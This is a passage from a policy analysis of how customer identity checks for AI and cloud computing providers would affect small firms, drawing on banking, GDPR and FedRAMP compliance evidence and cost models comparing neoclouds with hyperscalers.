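The state would hold a smaller record of use if people kept a signed credential on their phones and showed it directly to the AI provider, because the issuer would not have to confirm each login. According to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*, China's plan for 2026 to 2030 includes work on distributed digital identity, a family of designs that can work this way, but also calls for wider use of the national service. The plan calls for identity standards for AI agents too, but does not yet explain how an agent would prove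 that it has permission to act for a particular person.

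## What earlier identity and record-keeping rules did to small firms

Most firms outside China cannot rely on phone companies and the state to identify their users cheaply. Estimates of what AI checks would cost these firms are forecasts by officials who wanted a rule or trade groups that opposed one. Older rules on banking, online data and government cloud services only partly resemble checks on access to AI, but they have been in force long enough for researchers to measure some of their effects.

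### Compliance costs at community banks

The longest record comes from US community banks, small lenders that mostly serve one area. Every year the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, asks them to estimate what share of five types of expense goes to regulatory compliance. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) matches the answers from 2015 to 2024 with the banks' financial reports and compares the smallest quarter of banks with the largest quarter. In 2024 the smallest quarter had assets below $188 million, and the largest had more than $922 million. The table gives the range of yearly averages.

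| Type of expense | Share due to compliance, smallest quarter | Share due to compliance, largest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |

The smallest banks reported the higher share for every type of expense in every year. The gap was statistically significant in every case except legal expenses, where it was significant only in 2017. Siems and a CSBS colleague concluded that compliance costs behave like fixed overhead, which weighs more heavily on smaller banks (Williams, 2025).

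The survey's figures are bankers' own estimates, and only about one bank in ten supplied them. They cover all regulation, including capital and lending rules that have no counterpart in AI. Even the largest quarter of banks in the survey are community banks, so it doesn't compare small banks with very large ones such as JPMorgan.

Bankers' concern about regulation can also change faster than their compliance costs. Regulatory burden had been their top external concern but fell to sixth in the 2025 survey, according to CSBS's *Net Interest Margins Bump Reg Burden as Top Community Bank Concern* (2025), which mentions a changing political landscape. In the same survey, bankers still attributed more than a third of their accounting and auditing costs to compliance (CSBS, 2025).

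### What one customer check costs

In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated what 11 banks and credit unions spent in 2018 on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act alone. This 1970 law underlies American banks' customer checks and their reports on suspicious transactions. The totals ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. Compliance accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest institutions and less than 1% at the three largest. GAO warns that the sample is too small to represent the whole industry.

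Small institutions did not pay more to check each customer, however. GAO estimated that the check cost an average of $15 per new account, excluding later monitoring. The two smallest credit unions spent $7 and $8, while the two largest banks spent $44 and $6. Staff needed about 30 minutes for a personal account and more than an hour for a business account, where they often had to identify the beneficial owners.

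A new rule on beneficial owners took effect in 2018. One small credit union that opened one company account that year spent under $100 adapting to the rule. A very large bank that opened about 36,000 company accounts that year spent $3.7 million, or about $100 per account.

Small institutions could pay far more per report than large ones to monitor for suspicious behaviour. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. Larger banks commonly used software to raise alerts, while smaller ones relied on staff to observe customers and read daily lists of transactions. Four of the institutions filed three reports or fewer, at a cost of $887 to $17,773 per report. The two largest banks filed thousands, at $499 and $1,325 per report.

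Compliance costs at an AI service would probably also divide into per-customer and fixed costs. An identity check costs roughly the same per customer at any size, particularly if an outside company such as Persona does it. Monitoring requires software and trained reviewers even before any suspicious customer appears. But model developers already monitor requests to enforce their own terms, so a legal duty to monitor might add less to their costs than the Bank Secrecy Act added to a rural bank's.

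### Mergers and unwanted customers

The number of US commercial banks fell 27% between 2015 and 2024, from 5,338 to 3,914. Siems suggests that compliance costs may have accelerated consolidation, and cites earlier research in which larger banks spread fixed costs over more business while smaller ones often merged or left the market. The smallest banks in the survey earned a lower return on assets than the largest in eight of the ten years, which fits that explanation. But they also had more overdue loans, which could have lowered their profits regardless of compliance costs, and Siems does not claim that compliance caused the difference.

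In a 2016 study summarised by Siems, Cyree tracked bank holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets from 1991 to 2014 and inferred the regulatory burden from their profits, staffing and lending. Costs rose only modestly after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which made banks adopt formal customer identification programmes. The burden grew much more after the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. Profits and loans per employee fell, while staff numbers and salary costs rose. If regulation did push small banks to merge, customer identification was probably a minor reason.

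Banks in GAO's sample generally did not try to recover compliance costs from customers, but they also controlled those costs by limiting access to riskier products and services. One reason may be the number of reports that some customers require. In 2018, a credit union that served money services businesses, such as firms that cash cheques or transfer money, filed 17,691 reports on large cash transactions, which cost about $53,000 at $3 each. Another credit union in the same size range, $101 million to $200 million in assets, filed 42.

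A small AI provider might likewise refuse customers from certain countries to avoid screening them. Those customers would have to find a provider with a compliance department, so large providers could gain business even if no small provider closed. Neither GAO nor Siems measured where customers went after banks turned them away.

An exemption for small firms would reduce these pressures but could discourage firms from growing past the threshold. Siems reviews research in which banks near a regulatory threshold grew more slowly than banks well above or below it. An AI provider might similarly stop taking on customers to stay below a threshold.

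### Checking the critics' figures for the Bank Secrecy Act

The Cato Institute cites the Bank Secrecy Act to argue that broad know-your-customer rules for AI would produce many reports of little value. It writes that in a single year the act cost $59 billion and generated 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. All three figures appear in Anthony (2026), *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, also from Cato.

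The $59 billion estimate is the weakest of them. It comes from Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023), which was commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a seller of compliance services. Forrester surveyed 160 decision-makers in the United States and Canada and multiplied the average spending they reported in each country by the number of financial institutions there. But 62% of the respondents worked for institutions with at least $10 billion in assets, and none worked for one with less than $100 million. The median bank in Siems's survey that year had $370 million. Multiplying big institutions' costs by the number of all institutions will greatly overstate the total unless Forrester corrected for size, and its description of the method includes no such correction. The survey also included insurers and asset managers, and it covered financial-crime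 compliance in general.

The Heritage Foundation, another critic of the rules, estimated the cost of the US anti-money-laundering regime at $4.8 billion to $8 billion a year, a twelfth to a seventh of the figure now cited in the AI debate.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, lists 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, 4.8 million of suspicious activity, 1.8 million of foreign accounts and about 550,000 others. Three-quarters of the total are therefore routine cash reports. GAO found that a cash report cost banks about $7 on average, so all 21.5 million would cost about $150 million. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the total cost, most of which does not come from cash reports.

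For the 275 investigations, Anthony multiplied three numbers:

2,631 investigations × 11.7% that began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing × 89.3% of those that began with a suspicious-activity report ≈ 275

The two percentages match IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). Anthony estimated the 2,631 by averaging earlier years. The agency's criminal investigators began 1,412 non-tax and 1,380 tax investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, or 2,792 altogether, according to their annual report (IRS, 2025). With that total, Anthony's method gives about 292. Including investigations that began with a cash report or another filing raises the number to about 327. This small correction does little to weaken the argument.

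A bigger problem is that the figure covers only one agency and only the cases that a report started. In 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" such reports, according to FinCEN, and 88.6% of the investigations the IRS opened already had a filing on the main subject. In the GAO survey of six federal agencies, about 72% of staff who conducted investigations had used the reports to do so.

Anthony replies that banks should not have to file millions of reports just so investigators can look one up after they have noticed a crime. Police could get the same records from the bank with a warrant. This is a good objection to mass reporting, but a weaker one to identity records and logs that stay with the provider until an investigator asks for them. Most developers' logs work that way, as would the customer records in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud companies. That proposal's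 compulsory reports on AI training were closer to what Anthony criticises.

Raising the dollar thresholds would also reduce the number of reports. FinCEN calculated that doubling them would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious-activity reports by 21% in 2018, according to GAO. Law enforcement agencies generally worried about losing the information. Regulators would face the same choice between fewer reports and more information in any AI rule that required reports above some amount of computing power.

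### Websites and their suppliers after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. It provides the best-measured example of business customers moving to big suppliers for safety after a new rule, which might also happen after an AI rule. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) is a study of the outside companies that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social-media buttons.

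When someone opens a web page, the browser also contacts these suppliers, so a researcher can see which ones a site uses. The three economists chose more than 27,000 sites from the most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They visited each site repeatedly during 2018 through a connection that made them appear to be in France. At the start they recorded more than 375,000 links between sites and suppliers, or about 14 per site.

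One week after enforcement began, sites were using 15% fewer suppliers, and three-quarters of that drop happened within two days of the deadline. Sites were more likely to keep the leading suppliers than the others, and a measure of market concentration rose by 17%. That is a relative increase, not a gain of 17 percentage points in the leaders' market share. Google and Facebook accounted for most of it. Whether a site asked visitors for consent made no difference to the increase, so it came from the sites' choice of suppliers rather than from visitors' clicks.

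By the end of 2018 both overall measures had returned to their earlier levels. Advertising was the exception:

| Measure | All suppliers, after one week | Advertising, after one week | Advertising, end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers in use | 15% fewer | 24% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Concentration | 17% higher | 25.3% higher | 6.3% higher |

The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports the same main results and notes that regulators scrutinised advertising most closely.

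The recovery has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications for AI. Websites may have panicked at the deadline, cut suppliers they needed, and restored them once they understood the law. If so, the flight to safety is brief and policymakers can mostly ignore it. But regulators also did little to enforce the GDPR against this industry, which received no fines until the end of 2020. If websites returned to smaller suppliers because they faced little enforcement, a strictly enforced rule could have a lasting effect. The persistence in advertising fits the second explanation somewhat better.

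Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the later months. The use of such suppliers had been growing for over a decade and would probably have kept growing without the law, so a return to the old level may hide a loss. The law applied so widely that they had no clean group of unaffected sites for comparison. They observed which suppliers sites chose but not what the suppliers charged. Some suppliers benefited, since the use of privacy-compliance tools more than doubled.

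A software firm choosing a model developer may prefer a well-known one for similar reasons. But a website with 14 suppliers can drop three and keep running, while an AI product may depend on one or two models and would need a replacement before dropping one. The GDPR's purpose was also nearly the opposite of KYC's, since it gave companies reasons to collect and share less data about people, whereas identity checks make them collect more.

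### What data protection cost firms

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), a working paper revised in February 2026, estimated how the GDPR affected firms' costs. It compared EU firms with similar American firms before and after the GDPR to remove trends common to both. EU firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American firms.

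The economists then calculated that data would have to become 22% more expensive to produce such a response. Yet the firms' total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of most firms' costs. If data made up 2% of a firm's costs, a 22% increase would add at most 0.44% to the total. On this evidence, a rule can change how firms handle records without coming close to driving them out of business.

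Computing's *Regulation has made EU firms less data-hungry*, an article on an earlier version of the study, reported that data costs rose by 24% for software companies and 18% for manufacturers and services. Large companies that relied more on computing than on data saw smaller rises. This gives some support to the view that such rules entrench incumbents, although a difference of a few percentage points in a small cost would rarely decide which firms survive.

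Slides by Jiménez Hernández cite much larger figures from industry surveys, in which GDPR compliance cost about €1.7 million for a small or medium-sized organisation and more than €70 million for a large one. The slides also put the number of affected firms at over 20 million. If each had spent only €1.7 million, the total would be €34 trillion, nearly twice the EU's annual output. The surveys must therefore describe unusually large or heavily regulated firms within each group. A trade group's estimate of what an AI rule would cost "a small provider" should likewise be multiplied by the number of affected firms to see whether the total is plausible.

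### Approval to sell cloud services to the US government

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, vets the security of cloud services that US agencies want to use. It resembles the exemptions and approved lists in AI rules more than their identity checks, because officials decide which firms to approve.

By July 2024, FedRAMP had authorised fewer than 350 cloud services in ten years, and more than 75 others had an agency's approval but were still waiting for FedRAMP's review (FedRAMP, 2025). Under the old process, providers often spent years preparing documents, finding a federal agency to sponsor them and waiting, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). The sponsorship requirement favoured companies that already had contacts in government, since a newcomer had to persuade an agency to support a product the agency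 could not yet use.

The price of approval is harder to establish. In January 2026, FedRAMP was still only proposing to require providers to report what they paid for independent assessments (FedRAMP 2026). It promised not to disclose the figures or the companies' names unless the law required it, according to the law-firm alert *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*.

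Secureframe, which sells compliance software, described the old approval process as too slow and expensive for most cloud providers to attempt. A speaker in an interview it published called the process "optimized for an established company" that could invest heavily at the start, build a separate product for the government and perhaps wait years for a return. Secureframe has an interest in making the old process sound bad, but its description is consistent with the rate of fewer than 50 approvals a year.

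A small software firm can avoid part of the work of FedRAMP authorisation by running its product on a cloud that is already authorised, such as a hyperscaler's government cloud. The cloud company's approval then covers things like locked data centres and secure hardware, and the firm has to prove only that its own software and staff practices are safe. This makes entry cheaper for the software firm, but its hosting fees go to a company that already has approval, and the arrangement doesn't help a small host that runs its own machines. The reseller provision in the 2024 cloud proposal had the same weakness.

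In 2025 FedRAMP began replacing its old process with a scheme called 20x, which drops the sponsorship requirement and automates much of the assessment. FedRAMP (2025) reported that by September it had cleared the backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which runs the programme, announced a record 114 authorisations for the fiscal year by July, more than double the previous year's total. GovWhitePapers put the time to authorisation at about five weeks, down from more than a year, although the programme had lost 50 staff and about half its budget.

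The record does not show that newcomers were winning approval. Only four services had come through the 20x pilot by then. Much of the increase probably came from backlogged services that had found a sponsor years earlier, and the totals do not include provider size. Knox Systems (2026), another vendor, reports that providers could adopt the new rules from 4 July 2026 and must do so from 1 January 2027. It will be some time before anyone can measure whether small firms win approval more often.

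The reform at least shows that officials can shorten a queue with fewer people and without abandoning the checks. That is relevant to schemes like the exemption in the 2024 cloud proposal, which set no deadline for a decision. Delay would hurt an AI firm more, however. A cloud company without FedRAMP approval can still sell to everyone except federal agencies, whereas a data centre in Malaysia waiting for a US chip licence may have nothing to sell.

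## Do customer checks favour the largest cloud companies?

Small American banks pay no more than large ones to check a new customer, but they spread the cost of software, lawyers and reviewers over fewer customers. Small cloud companies would probably face the same disadvantage. Whether this would entrench Amazon, Microsoft and Google depends on how large those costs are and how much of the market the three would hold without any rule.

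### Who holds the market now

In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. Its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) put Microsoft's and Amazon Web Services' (AWS) 2024 shares of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) across the UK and the European Economic Area at 30–40% each. Google was third with 5–10%. Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital.

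The CMA attributed this mainly to economies of scale and to the money a rival must sink into data centres, networks and servers. Also, fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year, partly because cloud companies charge "egress fees" for moving data out and partly because each cloud's software works differently. Customer checks are not among the causes. Egan and Heim observed in 2023 that US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced AI computing.

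More recently, the market research firm Synergy Research Group valued worldwide cloud infrastructure services at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year. It put AWS's market share at 26%, Microsoft's at 19% and Google's at 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reported that AWS had lost three percentage points in a year and Microsoft one, while Google had gained three. Their combined share therefore fell from 62% to 61%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX/xAI 3%, and Anthropic and the neocloud CoreWeave 2% each.

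Neoclouds are growing much faster than the market. Their combined revenue exceeded $25 billion in 2025, and their fourth-quarter revenue reached $9 billion, more than triple the figure a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). Synergy attributes the growth to demand for AI chips exceeding what the hyperscalers could supply. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, expects revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026, and Nebius, a smaller rival based in Amsterdam, expects $3 billion to $3.4 billion.

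Shares of the whole cloud market are a somewhat misleading guide to the effects of rules on AI chip rental. The CMA found that renting AI chips is no substitute for ordinary cloud services, and that the few customers who rent them are mostly model developers. Synergy estimates that AI-specific services make up about a third of the cloud market, or $56 billion a quarter. If all of CoreWeave's $3.66 billion in quarterly revenue comes from these services, it has about 6.5% of that segment, compared with 2% of the whole market. Newcomers have already done well in chip rental, but much worse in the wider IaaS market that a rule like the 2024 proposal would cover.

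### The competition cases in London and Brussels

The CMA's inquiry recommended that the regulator investigate whether Microsoft and AWS should have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it write binding rules for each company. On 31 March 2026 the CMA decided not to open those investigations for now. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says Microsoft and Amazon had offered voluntary steps, including lower egress fees. It objects that the CMA has no legal framework for enforcing such promises and that rivals have no formal standing in the talks.

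In October the CMA reported that both companies had stopped charging departing customers to transfer their data and had started to connect their data centres with competitors', beginning with Google's. It kept open the option of a full investigation and promised another update in spring 2027.

The European Union has gone further. Its Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced two investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure are gatekeepers, and a third into how well the act suits cloud computing. In June, the Commission took the preliminary view that both are gatekeepers, although neither met the act's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's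 market leading cloud services*, 2026). It cited lock-in and high switching costs, and called the two companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*.

The Commission had not made a final decision by the end of November. Two people with direct knowledge expected it to confirm the designations within weeks and attach new conditions, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply. Fines under the act can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

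Both cases concern switching and compatibility rather than customer checks, but they matter here because a badly designed KYC rule would do longer-lasting damage where customers cannot easily switch providers. A business that moved to AWS because it was worried about a new rule could move back once the worry passed if switching were easy.

### A $2 million programme at two companies

Suppose a neocloud has 2,000 customers and $40 million in yearly revenue, and a hyperscaler has 2 million customers and $40 billion, so both earn $20,000 per customer. A rule requires each to run a checking programme, with its own lawyers, engineers, reviewers and secure storage, that costs $2 million a year plus $1 per customer for an annual check.

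Neocloud: $2,000,000 + (2,000 × $1) = $2,002,000, or 5% of revenue

Hyperscaler: $2,000,000 + (2,000,000 × $1) = $4,000,000, or 0.01% of revenue

As a share of revenue, the neocloud pays 500 times as much for the programme. Five per cent of revenue is a lot in this business. CoreWeave's adjusted operating income was about 10% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures in International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). At that margin, the neocloud in the example would earn about $4 million a year, and the programme would cost half of that.

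But a programme of this size would be a very small expense for CoreWeave. The table compares the same $2 million with the revenue of AWS, CoreWeave and Nebius, using AWS's current annual rate and 2026 forecasts for the other two. The Nebius forecast is from CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026).

| Company | Yearly revenue | $2 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
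| AWS | $184 billion | 0.001% |
| CoreWeave | $13.0–13.3 billion | 0.015% |
| Nebius | $3.0–3.4 billion | 0.06–0.07% |
| The example neocloud | $40 million | 5% |

Judged by cost, the firms at risk are perhaps a hundred times smaller than the neoclouds that now compete with AWS for the largest AI contracts. They include companies that might grow to the size of Nebius. A rule that kept them small would benefit larger neoclouds such as CoreWeave.

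The result changes if the neocloud can buy the checks from a specialist. A specialist charging $50,000 a year plus $3 per check would cost it $56,000, or 0.14% of revenue. The hyperscaler would pay $6.05 million for the same service, so it would keep its own programme. The two options cost the same at 975,000 customers, so buying would be cheaper for almost every company except the hyperscalers. The assumed fee is plausible if the specialist has enough clients, since 40 clients paying $50,000 each would cover a $2 million programme.

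### What real checks have cost

The figures in the example are assumptions, but estimates from earlier cases can replace them. In 2024 the US Commerce Department estimated that one check costs $39 and that updating and certifying a small firm's programme costs about $6,600 a year. At those rates the neocloud would pay about $84,600 a year, or 0.21% of revenue, and the hyperscaler about $78 million, or 0.2%. If each check cost $15, as auditors estimate for a bank's check on a new account, the checks would cost both companies 0.075% of revenue, excluding monitoring.

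The department and the small hosts that opposed the 2024 rule disagreed mainly about how much of the cost is fixed. Under the department's estimates, size gives almost no advantage, because almost all of the cost rises with the number of customers. The small hosts concluded the opposite because they added the cost of engineering, which one of them put at more than $1 million. For the example neocloud, that would be 2.5% of a year's revenue, or 0.5% a year if spread over five years.

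The department's version also assumes that large firms would keep doing checks by hand. A hyperscaler that automated the work and cut the cost from $39 to $1 would save $76 million a year, enough to justify spending tens of millions on the software. The neocloud would save only $76,000, too little to justify building its own. Over a few years the hyperscaler's cost would probably come to resemble the first version of the example, while the neocloud's would stay the same unless another company sold it the automation. Being able to buy checks from outside firms therefore matters more to small firms than what a check costs today.

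The burden also depends on revenue per customer. If the neocloud earned its $40 million from 20 customers instead of 2,000, the department's $39 checks would cost it $780 a year. A $2 million programme would still cost 5% of revenue, because its cost is fixed.

### Compared with chips and electricity

People who doubt that KYC would change the market point out that other costs already decide who can compete. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a neocloud needs about 2,300 H100s rented out around the clock to bring in $40 million a year in revenue. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $68 million, not including the building and electricity.

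Neoclouds report difficulties of this kind. Nebius lowered its 2026 forecast after a New Jersey site fell behind because the operator had shut down temporary power sooner than expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*. CoreWeave has about $46.9 billion of debt. It raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, about 37% in all, and demand stayed strong. While chips are this scarce, a small neocloud could probably pass a 5% cost on to its customers.

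This argument is right about proportions, but once the shortage ends and buyers can choose between suppliers, a company whose costs are 5% higher has to charge more or earn less. To illustrate the possible cost of weak competition, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above those in a well-functioning market would cost UK cloud customers around £500 million a year. A founder who has raised $68 million for chips must also still find the $2 million every year, starting before the company has many customers.

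Existing compliance staff save a hyperscaler little money relative to its revenue. If it already employed half of the people the programme needed, the programme's cost would fall from 0.01% of revenue to 0.0075%. Existing staff help more by saving time. The November rule on rented chips gave data centres 90 days to obtain a licence for existing rentals, and a neocloud that had never employed an export lawyer would spend much of that period finding one. Regulators could give smaller firms a longer transition, but this would leave the gap in the controls open for longer.

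### Identity tools that come with the cloud

A cloud company's check identifies the organisation renting the machines. Some rules would also require a record of which employee used them. Anthropic would have needed such a record under the June 2026 order on its models. Companies keep that information in identity and access management (IAM) systems, which store staff accounts and control what each person may open. Many use Microsoft's Active Directory.

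The CMA found that Microsoft has significant market power in several products, among them Windows Server, which includes Active Directory. Amazon and Google can pay Microsoft more for some of these products than certain Azure customers do. If a rule required customers to link staff accounts to logs of computing use, compliance would be easiest where one supplier provides both, so Azure would have an advantage over AWS and Google Cloud as well as over neoclouds.

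Regulators have begun to address this advantage. In October 2026, the CMA agreed with AWS and Microsoft to concentrate on how IAM works across clouds. It also proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and plans to examine whether Microsoft's bundling of security products limits choice. The final decision on that status is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). An AI rule could help by accepting logs and identity records in any common format. For now, the advantage remains, and paying an outside vendor $56,000 would not remove it, as it would the cost of a customer check.

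### Cautious customers and cautious lenders

After the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, websites temporarily favoured the largest suppliers. Cloud customers might react more slowly, because so few of them switch providers. A hospital that has kept its records with a small host for six years will not leave over a rumour about an audit. A known name matters most to businesses choosing a provider for the first time, and most of them will still be with that provider in ten years. The market is growing by 55% a year, so more than a third of the spending in the third quarter of 2026 did not exist a year earlier. Some of that came from existing customers buying more, and the rest came from these new customers.

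So far, buyers do not appear to distrust the leading neoclouds. Nebius told investors that its customers had committed to longer contracts at higher prices and paid more in advance. CoreWeave has a backlog of $132.5 billion. But these are signs of a shortage of computing capacity as much as of trust, and they don't show whether buyers trust hosts with 30 employees.

Lenders may be the more important audience for these checks. Neoclouds buy chips with borrowed money, and Katten advises lenders to add export-control checks to their underwriting after the November rule and to extend the clauses that define a default. A data centre that failed to screen a Chinese-owned customer could then face action from its bank as well as from the Commerce Department. Lenders would want proof of a sound screening programme before lending, and a new neocloud would have the least to show. Amazon, which finances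 much of its building from its own revenue, faces far less of this scrutiny.

A neocloud could avoid most customer checks by renting all its capacity to one well-known company. IREN, which recently became a neocloud, has a five-year contract with Microsoft worth $9.7 billion, and Nebius has a five-year, $12 billion agreement with Meta. Checking Microsoft's identity costs next to nothing. If KYC duties made such contracts more attractive than serving 2,000 small customers, neoclouds could keep growing while becoming suppliers to the hyperscalers instead of rivals. Market-share figures might not show the change for some time. The existing contracts have other explanations, chiefly the size of the orders, so they are not evidence that this has begun.

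The November rule's exclusion for companies with US headquarters is a different kind of advantage, because it depends on nationality and not on size.

### Why a careful small firm might want a rule

A company that voluntarily checks its customers loses business to one that doesn't. In the example, the neocloud pays $56,000 a year for an outside checking service. If the checks led it to turn away three average customers, it would lose $60,000 in revenue, more than the service costs, and those customers could sign up with a competitor that checks less.

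In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari considers the checks straightforward for a single provider but difficult to coordinate between providers. The software that recognises AI training also becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work across several providers. A common minimum set of checks would help with coordination, because a customer refused by one provider would face the same questions at the others.

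The benefit goes to careful companies of every size, but it is proportionally largest for small ones, because losing three customers matters to them and not to a hyperscaler with 2 million. This is probably the best reason for a small provider to support a rule, but it depends on enforcement. If regulators inspect only famous companies, careless small hosts keep their advantage over careful ones, and the rule only adds costs for honest people. The benefit also depends on what other countries do, which is why Egan and Heim wanted the United States to seek consistent international standards.

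### What the companies have asked for

Microsoft and Amazon both objected to the 2024 draft, which doesn't fit a simple account of the largest cloud companies seeking rules to shut out rivals. A better explanation is that these companies have the most foreign customers to lose and would have had by far the most people to check.

Amazon and Microsoft have also resisted rules aimed at their size. After the Commission's findings in June 2026, Amazon argued that the burden of the Digital Markets Act could undermine Europe's competitiveness, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google Cloud and Google's Gemini AI services, as Maruccia reported in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. Amazon has also repeated its concern about overlapping regulations. That complaint has some merit in Europe, where both companies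 already faced the EU Data Act's rules on compatibility between clouds. Together they had 55% of the European cloud market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026).

Small hosts opposed the 2024 draft outright through their trade group. The interests of the large neoclouds are less clear. CoreWeave can absorb a fixed cost, as the hyperscalers can, but like the small hosts it depends on suppliers and lenders who may demand proof of good screening. It would gain from a rule that is expensive to obey and lose from one whose outcome depends on reputation. Companies like it can state a preference during the open comment period on the November rule.

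### Thresholds, shared checks and safe harbours

Legislators can shift the balance in several ways, and some popular ones do much less than they seem to.

The simplest option is to exempt small providers. If companies with less than $50 million in revenue did not have to check their customers, the neocloud would spend nothing on checks. But it has 2,300 H100s, about three times the 750 at which the November rule starts to require a licence for renting to a Chinese company, and a restricted customer could rent all of them without anyone checking its identity. The exemption would also give the company a good reason to keep its revenue below $50 million. At $51 million and 2,550 customers, it would have to spend 3.9% of revenue on its own programme. If it could buy checks for 0.11% of revenue instead, crossing the threshold would add little cost, but the company would then have had little need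 for the exemption.

A threshold for customers weakens security less, because it still covers the biggest renters whichever provider they use. Egan and Heim proposed one for this purpose. If providers had to check only the largest 1% of their customers, the neocloud would check 20 companies. But if it still had to run its own programme, it would save only $1,980 of its $2,002,000 cost. The threshold substantially reduces a provider's costs only if a provider with no customers above it needs no programme. The rule has to state this exemption expressly, because otherwise every provider would need lawyers and systems to show that it has nobody to check.

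The number of providers a rule covers also depends on where its threshold is set. Biden's revoked order on AI required reports about computing clusters with fast connections between the machines and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is about 100,000 H100s, far more than the example neocloud has. The November rule's limit for one restricted customer is more than 130 times lower, so it concerns many more providers.

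Providers could also share checks. If five accepted the same verified identity and split the $3 cost, the neocloud would save $4,800 a year. Sharing a whole programme would save far more because it divides the fixed cost. Ten neoclouds of the same size that ran a $2 million programme together would each pay $202,000, or 0.5% of revenue. Sharing carries antitrust risk, so Egan and Heim wanted the US government to publish guidance on what competitors may share. Hyperscalers need it less, since their customer lists already cover much of the market.

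| Design | Neocloud's yearly cost | Share of neocloud's revenue | Share of hyperscaler's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every provider runs its own programme | $2,002,000 | 5.0% | 0.01% |
| Own programme, largest 1% of customers only | $2,000,020 | 5.0% | 0.005% |
| Ten neoclouds share one programme | $202,000 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Neocloud buys the checks | $56,000 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Neocloud buys checks on the largest 1% only | $50,060 | 0.13% | 0.005% |
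| Neocloud exempt by size | $0 | 0% | 0.01% |

Buying the checks closes about 97% of the gap without leaving any customer unchecked, but it works only if regulators accept bought-in checks. A safe harbour is meant to give companies that assurance by protecting them from penalties if they have followed stated steps. For example, a rule could say that a cloud company is not liable for a customer's convincing lies if it used an approved checking service and acted on its warnings. Without a safe harbour, a cautious neocloud might buy the service and then hire its own lawyers to check the service's work.

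Penalties alone do not favour large firms on average. Suppose one customer in 20,000 causes a violation each year, and each violation costs $250,000, the fixed sum in the 2024 draft. The neocloud would expect to pay $25,000 a year and the hyperscaler $25 million, which is 0.06% of revenue for both. But the hyperscaler would pay close to the average every year, while the neocloud would pay nothing in about nine years out of ten and $250,000 in the other. Investors and lenders dislike unpredictable losses in a small company, so a safe harbour is worth more to the neocloud than the expected saving in penalties.

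The November rule has no such safe harbour for customer checks, and it does not define "sufficient information", so an approved list of steps is an obvious thing for small companies to request in their comments. A safe harbour that is too generous would encourage providers to buy the cheapest approved check and stop using their own judgement, and a determined front company would soon learn how to pass it. The protection should therefore lapse when a provider ignores warning signs among its own customers, such as a two-person firm that rents 700 chips.

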